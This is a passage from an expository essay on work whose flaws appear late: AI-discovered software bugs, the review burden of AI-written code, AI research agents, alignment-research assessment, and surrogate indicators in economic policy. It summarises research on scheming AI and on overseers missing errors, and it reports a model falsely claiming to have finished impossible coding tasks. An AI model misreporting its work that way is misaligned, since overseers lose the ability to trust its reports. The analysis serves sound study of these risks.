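Suppose the byte numbers run from 0 to 15 and then wrap around, as on a clock. A number up to 7 steps ahead of another counts as later, and one further ahead counts as earlier. The hole begins at 3, the highest acknowledged byte is 6, and an attacker sends an acknowledgement that starts at 12. That start is 6 steps ahead of 6, so it counts as later than 6, but it is 9 steps ahead of 3, so it counts as earlier than 3. Both conditions are true, so the program deletes its only hole, tries to add another, and crashes. In normal use, the byte numbers were always close enough together for the subtraction to work, but the program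 didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could choose one that was too far away.

Everything needed to find this hidden defect had been in the source code since 1998. A reviewer had to notice a missing check that seemed not to matter, connect it to a crash that seemed impossible, and remember how computers compare numbers that wrap around. The Anthropic researchers ran their search of OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

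As with CFCs, whether a check could have found the fault depended on who was checking. Nobody had found this fault in 27 years, until a company could do it for the price of a used car.

The second bug better illustrates how later changes create danger. It was in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table can hold numbers only up to 65,535, and the programmers used 65,535 to mark parts that had not yet been assigned to a slice. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last slice is number 65,535, and FFmpeg treats an empty space as part of that slice. It then writes data where it should not and crashes.

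The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when a programmer reorganised the code around it. A reviewer in 2003 could have noted that the table had limited room. To avoid creating the vulnerability, the programmer in 2010 would have had to know about a seven-year-old shortcut. The repeated 0.02 in the refund example poses the same kind of problem.

VentureBeat reports, citing Anthropic, that fuzzers had run the flawed section of FFmpeg five million times without triggering the bug. By the rule of three, this suggests that fewer than about one in 1.7 million similar inputs would trigger it. But that estimate applies only to inputs like those the fuzzers tried, and an attacker can choose files deliberately and needs only one that works. Carlini and colleagues thought this bug would be hard to turn into a serious attack, so the danger in this case was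 modest.

The researchers' wider claims need more caution. In April 2026 they reported thousands of other severe vulnerabilities, but they could not publish the details for others to check because more than 99 per cent of everything they had found was still unpatched. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Anthropic says that outside security firms reproduce issues before it reports them to a project. The researchers also concentrated on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm these automatically. There is no such test for technical debt, and a model that is good at finding crashes may not be able to tell which code will be hard to change.

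By GitHub's figures, finding a fault took four years and releasing a fix took a month, so detection was the slow part. If AI can find thousands of faults in a month, repair by the volunteers who maintain old programs may become the slow part instead. Known faults in the repair backlog can be more dangerous than unknown ones, because attackers may learn of them or find them with similar models.

### Writing faster than people can read

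Maintainers also face more new code. Liu and colleagues cite a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) that Anthropic had Claude write in early 2026. Its repository shows 3,957 commits by Claude and nearly 500,000 added lines within a few weeks.

Suppose a careful reviewer can read 300 lines an hour for five hours a day, though the right figure depends heavily on the code. One person would then need about 333 working days, or roughly a year and a half, to read 500,000 lines. If Claude wrote them in four weeks, about 17 people would have to read full time to keep up, or six if they read three times as fast. Some of the lines probably replaced earlier ones, so the finished compiler would take less time to read.

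People can learn a good deal about a compiler without reading its code, by compiling a large existing program and checking whether the result runs. Anthropic says this one can compile a working Linux kernel, which is a demanding test of whether the compiler works today. The test provides much less evidence about what will happen when somebody has to adapt half a million unfamiliar lines of code to a new kind of processor.

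Most companies can still read every change their agents make. In the pull requests that Pham and Ghaleb studied, the median agent changed 90 lines. If the 1,300 agent changes that Stripe merged each week were about that size, they would total 117,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, reading them would take 390 hours a week, or the full-time work of about 16 reviewers. Stripe can spread this work across a large engineering staff. A company that expects AI to replace most of its engineers would have far fewer people to read the code, and in five years it might have nobody who remembers why the code looks as it does.

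## Research agendas

A research agenda is a plan for which questions to study and in what order. Its flaws can be harder to find than a faulty line of code, because the harm can come from research that it left out. Suppose the medical funder in the earlier example follows its AI-drafted dementia plan and puts most of its money into one hypothesis. If that work produces a drug that delays the disease by six months, people will probably call the plan a success. Another hypothesis might have led to a drug that delays it by three years, but nobody would know because the plan left it out and nobody ran the experiments.

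Research results are easier to judge than research agendas. When scientists report that a drug slowed memory loss, others can check the data, redo the statistics and run another trial. The worth of an agenda is the value of what it leads to minus the value of what the same people and money would otherwise have produced. A panel has to guess both values before it approves the agenda, and ten years later it can observe only the first.

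Choosing an agenda is also a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria of success. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, borrows Jan Leike's scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down the rule they use. Others are "hard to supervise", meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. The paper includes steering a body of research in this group, because somebody has to decide which directions deserve resources and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

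### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts judge research ideas before anyone carries them out. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for research on language models, some from human researchers and some from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea to carry out, 19 from people and 24 from the agent. The researchers could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their projects. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

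| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, though their final deficit could be due to chance because the study covered only 43 ideas. Scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting at first even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

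*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) repeats Si and colleagues' explanation that reviewers of a finished project have experimental results to go on, while reviewers of an idea often speculate. The way the agent chose its ideas may also have contributed. It generated about 4,000 starting ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. This favours ideas that look good before anyone tries them, as picking the best-looking of 16 versions of a program does, but on a far larger scale. Effort could also have played a part, since people spent an average of 113 hours on the human ideas and 94 on the AI ones, although reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

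The overestimate became apparent within three months, which is quick for research. The reviewers judged each project as soon as it was finished, so the study does not show which ideas other scientists will still be using in ten years.

### How well experts predict good research

Funders were judging research proposals long before AI systems wrote any. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score each grant application, and the agency converts the scores to percentiles, where 0 is best. The largest study of these scores covered more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Better scores were consistently associated with more publications and citations. Among applicants with similar records and backgrounds, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15 per cent fewer citations, so the panels seem to have learned something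 from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They looked only at the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. In a random pair of grants, one with more citations than the median and one with fewer, the scores ranked the more cited grant higher about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

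The reported figures imply a correlation of about 0.09 between score and outcome. In the example of the 16 versions, choosing by a score that weak would improve the result by 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for a score that predicted the outcome perfectly. The comparison is rough because citations don't follow a bell curve.

The two analyses are compatible. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. Reviewers have trouble ranking the sound ones, and would probably have the same trouble with plans written by AI systems, which are likely to be fluent and free of obvious mistakes.

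Journals have an easier job because they judge completed research. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) followed manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals and found that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 of 1,008 manuscripts, and 757 of the rejected ones appeared elsewhere. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' summary of the study, *分析科学同行评审的有效性* (2015), reports that papers with lower reviewer scores later received fewer citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without peer review.

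The journals accepted only about one in thirteen of the papers that eventually appeared somewhere, so they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time even if they had chosen at random. The result gives no sign that the journals could spot exceptional work, but it is only weak evidence that they were biased against it. *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* also objects that citations are a poor measure of whether a paper broke new ground. In economics, reviewers seem to do better. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes work by Card and DellaVigna showing that reviewers' recommendations helped predict which papers would be among the 2 per cent most cited. Even among rejected papers, the ones reviewers had preferred later received more citations.

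All of these studies evaluate grants or papers one at a time, and they leave out research that nobody did. How well people choose whole research agendas is therefore mostly unknown. People are poor enough at ranking good proposals that an AI system might match them without being very good.

### Errors that nobody planted

Bowkis and colleagues focus on AI developers' hope of using AI agents for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Each generation of agents would help make the next one safe. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be catastrophically wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

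One argument starts from the claim that a safety assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can learn from these about the powerful system. The claim seems right, because even when bad behaviour is easy to score, a person still has to decide whether a good score today means a more capable model will behave well in a setting the test did not cover.

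They argue that the research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody detects. They point to nineteenth-century scientists, who widely accepted without evidence that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light. They also cite a current AI model, GPT-5.5, which falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of test cases. But the testers caught these errors because they knew the tasks were impossible. Errors that everybody misses can't be counted, so the closest evidence is probably Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which hurried raters approved most of a trained model's wrong answers.

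Human research contains undetected errors too, so the argument also depends on AI errors being harder to find than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this. One is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they overlook. Wen and colleagues' results support this, at least for small models.

Agents may also make "alien" mistakes, unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, and the file name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer used to looking for human errors may not think of this. However, odd mistakes can also be easier to notice than familiar ones, and once reviewers know that agents leak information through file names, they can check every file name automatically.

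A more practical worry is that agents can write papers faster than people can read them, so reviewers rush and the links between studies become harder to trace. A developer could instead base its assessment on a few key papers, but it would then have to trust whoever chose them, possibly another agent.

Some future safety arguments may rest on concepts that people cannot follow at all, though there is little evidence about this yet. People could refuse to rely on any argument they don't understand, but they would lose whatever was correct in it.

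The last reason is that AI research may be more correlated than human research, because copies of one model share weights, training and data. This may be the most serious of the five, since it can lead people to a false conclusion even when no study contains a mistake.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no figures for how much the shared theory matters.

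Suppose that a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone studies it. A study has an 80 per cent chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 40 per cent chance if it is unsafe, so each favourable result doubles the odds that the system is safe. If ten studies all come out favourable and are independent, those odds are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.1 per cent.

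Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the shared theory is false. In that case, the studies cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one, and each has an 80 per cent chance of a favourable result either way. The calculation becomes:

P(ten favourable | safe) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

P(ten favourable | unsafe) = (0.8 × 0.4¹⁰) + (0.2 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.0216

P(unsafe | ten favourable) = 0.0216 / (0.107 + 0.0216) ≈ 17%

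Nearly all of the 17 per cent comes from the possibility that the theory is false. More studies of the same kind hardly reduce it.

| Favourable studies | Chance of "unsafe" if the studies are independent | Chance of "unsafe" if a shared theory has a 20% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

One more favourable study that did not depend on the theory would lower the chance that the system is unsafe from 17 per cent to about 9. Testing the theory itself would help more. If tests reduced the chance that the theory is false from 20 per cent to 5, the same ten studies would leave about a 5 per cent chance that the system is unsafe. With the chance of a false theory still at 20 per cent, however, the system would have about a 41 per cent chance of being unsafe if a false theory made favourable results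 certain instead of 80 per cent likely.

The 20 per cent figure is invented, and choosing a real one is the hard part. Reviewers who know about a shared assumption can argue about how likely it is to be false, but others may not notice it at all, especially if it seems obvious to everyone in the field. Human researchers have this problem too. Ten dementia studies that all use the same strain of mouse would support a drug less strongly than they appear to. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate between AI systems, or splitting the question into smaller ones, would solve the problem, because neither method has a good way of recombining correlated answers.

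### Whether the errors show in time

Scientists often make errors of judgement and correct them later, when further experiments fail. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. The last premise of Bowkis and colleagues' argument is that alignment research lacks safe feedback of this kind. A company that trusts an optimistic safety assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake, and might then be unable to withdraw it.

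Few research agendas prevent their own errors from being corrected. If a dementia research plan backs the wrong hypothesis, the trials will fail and the funder can change course, though patients will have lost years. The funder gets much poorer feedback on hypotheses the plan left out, because no trial will test them.

Even alignment research gets some feedback, because developers see today's models misbehave and can change how they train them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this misbehaviour is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Methods that work on these models may fail on ones more capable than people, and with those models there could be no chance to recover from the first serious error.

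In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he believes people have a real chance of automating this research safely, though he sees many ways to fail. He would start with empirical work, such as experiments on existing models, because people can evaluate it more easily than conceptual work. If that produced agents as good at alignment research as the best human experts, those agents could help with the harder conceptual problems. Carlsmith also takes some comfort that hard-to-evaluate work causes trouble in many fields, including research on making AI more capable. This should slow capabilities research, and it gives companies a commercial reason to find better ways of evaluating AI work.

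A critic replied that most companies can wait for results. If they hire a bad head of marketing, they will eventually notice that they have no new customers. Similarly, a company could tell an AI system to earn money and reward it only a year after the money arrives, when accountants and courts have had time to discover any fraud. Such a method might automate much of the economy without making anyone better at judging work in advance. If so, the commercial incentive that Carlsmith counts on would be weaker than it looks, and weakest for the most damaging of the flaws that appear late.

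This objection does not defeat his plan to begin with empirical research. People would still have to make many fuzzy decisions, because even an automated test requires someone to choose which behaviour to look for and how to interpret the result. But the research would give them a record, which they hardly have at present, of how often agents' judgements were right on questions that experiments can settle.

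### What research agents have done so far

Two studies from the summer of 2026 show how much depends on whether a quick score is available. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper from Anthropic's research programmes, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, to fix in small language models. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score. They kept trying for up to 48 hours.

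The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

Chen and colleagues combined three to five such scores by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by fixing one form of deception and ignoring another. The best methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

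For comparison, 28 researchers experienced in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea for one of the same problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems people attempted, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts.

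The researchers tested each model soon after training it, and the simulated conversations in their audits had at most five turns. They did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would undergo. The geometric mean protects only against failures that somebody has chosen to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, so experiments on them will be slow, and safety may improve more slowly than capability.

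People had chosen the problems and the tests, which is much of the work of setting a research agenda. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left more of the judgement to the agents. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper, which the original scientists then graded as if reviewing it for the conference. The scientists gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

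The agents handled the engineering well and proposed hypotheses similar to the scientists' initial ones. But they gave up the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five.

A negative result from a weak experiment is a poor reason to abandon a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and an experiment has a 20 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A negative result should lower the estimate from 30 to about 27 per cent. If the experiment had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect, a negative result would lower it to about 4 per cent. An agent that treats the two results alike will drop good ideas early, and a funder who later reads its plan may never learn why they are missing.

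The scientists also graded each paper soon after the agent finished it. But they had already spent months on the same question and knew how one approach had turned out, which gave them some of the hindsight that ordinary reviewers rarely have. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The scientists may have preferred their own approach, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. Two questions are also a small sample, although a run on one of them with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

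Agents thus seem to do well when they get a score within the hour and badly when they have to decide what is worth pursuing. Newer models may close this gap, but neither study could show whether a direction an agent chose will prove worthwhile in five years.

### More papers on fewer topics

Chen and colleagues' agents also tended to try similar ideas. They used the same basic training method in 98 per cent of their attempts to reduce flattery, and a different one in 95 per cent of their attempts to reduce power seeking. On some other problems, they switched methods when another began to score better. During a run, their ideas became slightly less varied while their scores kept rising, so the scores gave no sign of any harm from the lost variety.

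*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first research project 1.37 years sooner than those who did not.

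To measure how much ground papers covered, Hao and colleagues used a language model to place each paper at a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They compared the spread of a batch of AI papers with that of a batch of other papers and found that the AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less ground. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of about 200 smaller fields. Follow-on engagement between scientists was also 22 per cent lower for AI research. The amount of available data apparently explained where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity and funding did not.

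If this narrowing is harmful, the harm is diffuse. Each scientist gains from using AI, and no single paper is at fault, so even a careful referee could not have objected to any of them on these grounds. The pattern became visible only when researchers compared a very large number of papers.

It is less certain that this narrowing is harmful. The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed science as a whole by that much. Topics with plenty of data may also be the ones where scientists can make the most progress. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI tends to be more novel and to receive more citations, in both the short and long term. Research can cover fewer topics and still be more novel, because every paper in a crowded field can combine ideas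 in a new way. Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' data was older machine learning, which scientists applied to questions they had chosen themselves. Hao and colleagues' figures for recent language models show a similar pattern but are preliminary.

An AI system that drafts research plans could narrow science more directly, because it would choose the questions as well as help to answer them. In the dementia plan, a panel would more easily approve a hypothesis with large sets of brain scans behind it than one that nobody has collected data on, because the first would have more published evidence. AI reviewers might not correct this. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with human experts. If one funder chose the hypothesis with more evidence, it would do little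 damage, since others would probably back different ones. But if a dozen funders asked the same model for a plan, they might all leave out the same hypotheses, and a panel that read only its own plan would not know.

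## Economic policies judged by early indicators

Research funders never see what the hypotheses they rejected would have produced, but governments can test some economic policies by offering a programme to people chosen by lottery and comparing them with those who missed out. The results often come too late to help with the decision. If a preschool programme is supposed to raise earnings, officials cannot compare the children's adult earnings for another twenty years, so they rely on early indicators such as test scores. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog points out that researchers typically report a gain of 0.2 standard deviations in test scores, but people want to know whether the children will find better jobs and escape poverty.

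### What makes an indicator valid

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). An early indicator has to capture any relationship between the treatment and the outcome that matters. For an economic policy, this means that the policy affects the late outcome only through the indicator. Suppose two children have the same test scores and similar backgrounds, but only one went to preschool. If test scores are a valid indicator, knowing which child went to preschool does not help anyone predict which will earn more. In symbols, with W for the policy, Y for the late outcome, S for the indicator and X for people's characteristics beforehand:

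W ⊥ Y | S, X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and everything after the bar is already known.

A strong correlation between test scores and earnings is not enough to satisfy this condition. Scores may predict earnings well among children in general but not capture a particular programme's full effect on earnings. Smaller classes, for example, may affect earnings partly through social skills that tests do not fully measure.

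Hidden common causes are another problem. Children with rich parents may score higher and also get better jobs through their parents' contacts, so past data will exaggerate how much a rise in scores is worth. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that forecasts overstate long-term effects when they ignore such causes.

### A forecast with the wrong sign

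Suppose a school programme raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and past data link one standard deviation to 10 per cent higher earnings. The forecast is 0.2 × 10, or 2 per cent higher earnings. But the programme makes room for extra lessons by cutting the time children spend working and playing together. They become worse at cooperating, which nobody measures, and this lowers their later earnings by 3 per cent. The true effect is:

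(0.2 × 10%) − 3% = −1%

The programme looks like a success but makes the children poorer. This happens whenever the unmeasured effect is worse than −2 per cent, because it then outweighs the forecast gain of 2 per cent. A larger trial would not help, because it would only measure the gain of 0.2 more precisely. If the unmeasured effect were +3 per cent instead, the true gain would be 5 per cent, and officials might reject an excellent programme because its forecast gain was only 2 per cent.

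Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the early indicator but worsens the late outcome. A well-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s. Some patients have irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths, and regulators had approved drugs on that basis. The trial randomly gave patients a drug or a placebo. It admitted only people whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the early indicator was favourable for every participant.

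After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the deaths. They found the harm within months because they counted deaths as well as heartbeats. Measuring the final outcome is much harder when it is a child's income at 35.

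### Combining several indicators

If one indicator misses part of a policy's effect, measuring several may capture more of it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several indicators into a single forecast of the late outcome. The method needs two sets of data. The first, from the trial, includes who joined the programme and their early indicators, but not the late outcome. The second includes the early indicators and the late outcome for other people, and need not show who joined a programme.

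The researchers use the separate records to work out the average late outcome for people with given indicators and characteristics:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This prediction is the surrogate index. They calculate it for everyone in the trial, then estimate the policy's long-term effect by subtracting the control group's average from the participants' average. In the simplest case, they multiply the policy's effect on each indicator by that indicator's weight and add up the results.

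In the school example, suppose someone had also measured cooperation and found that it fell by 0.3 standard deviations. If, in past data, children with equal test scores went on to earn 10 per cent more for each additional standard deviation of cooperation, the index gives (0.2 × 10) − (0.3 × 10), or −1 per cent. The index gives the right answer here only because someone thought to measure cooperation.

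The method depends on three assumptions. People in the programme and the control group must be comparable, which a lottery ensures. The indicators together must meet Prentice's condition. And the link between the indicators and the late outcome must be the same in the separate records as in the trial. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption comparability and observe that researchers rarely discuss it. It is hard to meet for slow outcomes, because linking test scores at five to earnings at thirty requires records of people who were five at least 25 years ago, and employers may since have changed which skills they pay for.

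Researchers cannot test these assumptions without the trial's late outcomes, but they can try to relax them. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) does this for cases in which unrecorded factors distort the estimates.

### A job programme with nine years of results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a programme whose long-term results they already had. In the 1980s, California introduced Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) to help people on welfare find work. In Riverside, staff encouraged participants to take any job they could get. A lottery put 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group, and over the next nine years the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

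The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to forecast them from the early ones. They estimated the link between early and late outcomes using data from 13,725 people in three other parts of California. The table compares the index with a simple forecast that assumes the average effect so far will continue. Companies that run online experiments also use this simple kind of forecast, sometimes with a conversion factor, and *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls such forecasts "autosurrogates".

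| Data used | Forecast if the early effect continues | Forecast from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 6 years | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside's large early gains faded, so an official who extrapolated from the first 18 months would have predicted almost twice the true effect. The index's prediction was within 0.3 points of the true effect.

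At three months, however, the index's forecast was more than five points too low, even though its standard error was only 0.3 points. A standard error reflects only chance variation in the sample, so it doesn't include error from anything the indicators miss. The researchers could tell that 18 months of data were enough because they had all nine years to compare them with.

They also used the late results to check the assumptions. With three months of indicators, being in the programme still predicted 5.2 points more employment than the indicators explained, which clearly violates Prentice's condition. With 18 months, the unexplained part was 0.4 points, which could easily have been chance. The comparability assumption held up less well. Even with 18 months of indicators, people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than similar people elsewhere, a gap unlikely to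 be due to chance. The index's accuracy may therefore be partly luck.

Athey and colleagues also calculated what could be concluded from the first 18 months without assuming Prentice's condition, which nobody could have tested at the time. The effect on employment could then have been anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so even the sign of the forecast depended on that assumption.

Researchers have recommended building a public library of indices, based on early indicators, that have matched late results in past programmes. The library would be most useful for familiar kinds of policy. An index's success over a short period is also little evidence that it will work over twenty years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a business experiment in which an index needed about a month of data to match the effect on revenue over 18 months. When the researchers instead chose whom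 to target by maximising revenue in the first one to six months, the result was not detectably better than the company's existing practice.

An AI system that drafts policies could make the index less reliable. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict sales. If its past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in buying. Clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so clicks no longer predict sales as they did before. An AI system that drafted a thousand school programmes and submitted the one with the best forecast would be selecting for anything that moves the indicators. It might well choose a programme that drills children for the test, even if past gains in scores came mostly from better teaching. Adding more indicators makes it harder to get a good forecast this way,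 but the system could then search for designs that improve all of them.

### A housing experiment that seemed to have no effect on earnings

Between 1994 and 1998, the US government's Moving to Opportunity experiment enrolled 4,604 poor families living in public or subsidised housing in five cities. A lottery divided them into three groups. The first group received vouchers that helped pay the rent on a private home, but for the first year the families could use them only in areas with a poverty rate below 10 per cent. The second group received ordinary housing vouchers, and the control group received none.

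Early studies found that moving improved adults' health and families' safety but had no significant effect on the earnings of adults or older children. These results would have disappointed anyone judging the vouchers as an economic policy.

*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) used tax records up to 2012 to follow the children into adulthood. Those who were under 13 at the time of the lottery and whose families used the restricted voucher had incomes $3,477 a year higher in their mid-twenties, 31 per cent above the control group's average of $11,270. They were also more likely to go to college. Children aged 13 to 18 seem to have done slightly worse after moving, perhaps because the move disrupted their friendships, though most of those differences could be due to chance. Adults' earnings still showed no clear change.

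The parents' earnings were a poor indicator because the vouchers helped young children by letting them spend more of their childhood in a better area, not by raising their parents' earnings. When Chetty and colleagues used only data up to 2008 and did not separate the children by age, they found no effect on the children either. To find the benefit, researchers needed later data and had to look at the younger children separately.

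A search through many subgroups may turn up a large effect by chance. But Chetty and colleagues had predicted larger gains for younger children, based on a separate study of more than five million families. They also calculated that chance alone would produce results like theirs less than 1 per cent of the time, even after allowing for the many subgroups researchers had examined. Their estimate that a move raises a young child's lifetime earnings by about $302,000 is less certain, because it uses income in the mid-twenties as an early indicator of earnings over the next forty years.

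### A preschool programme whose gains reversed

Tennessee's prekindergarten programme for four-year-olds from low-income families had the opposite pattern. It looked good on inspection because it met nine of the ten quality standards that a national research institute recommended at the time. In *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (2022), Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues followed 2,990 children who had applied to oversubscribed sites in two successive years. A lottery at each site decided which children were offered a place and which went on a waiting list.

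At the end of the prekindergarten year, children who had attended did better on tests, especially in literacy. A year later, most of this advantage had disappeared. By third grade, when children are about nine, those who had attended scored lower than the others in mathematics and science. By sixth grade they scored lower in reading as well, and the gaps had grown. Those who had attended also broke school rules more often, and 11.7 per cent were receiving special education, compared with 8.4 per cent of the others. The difference in special education may be partly due to schools having an extra year to identify children in the programme who needed it.

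The early gains come from a smaller group of 1,076 children whose parents agreed to extra testing. In the first year of the study, only about a quarter of parents agreed. This selection probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the group's sixth-grade results were similar to those for the whole sample.

Most studies of state programmes could not have found such a reversal. The usual method compares children who have just finished prekindergarten with slightly younger ones who are about to start. This works for the first comparison, which almost always shows gains, but a year later both groups have attended, so there is no control group.

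Durkin and colleagues could not identify anything distinctive about Tennessee that would explain the losses. Later schooling may be part of the explanation, since the 12 per cent of children who went on to better schools with better teachers did benefit from the programme by third grade. If so, the programme's effect depended partly on the schools children attended afterwards, and nobody could have judged it by studying the prekindergarten classrooms alone.

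Sixth-grade scores are also only an early indicator. In a 2009 study of Head Start, a federal preschool programme, children's test-score gains faded, yet they did better as adults than siblings who had not attended. A later analysis weakened that finding, and children who attended more recently seemed mostly to do worse than their siblings. So it is too early to say whether Tennessee's programme will lower the children's earnings. According to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*, the first results have already contributed to a 2016 law meant to improve the programme's quality.

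### Taxes designed in a simulation

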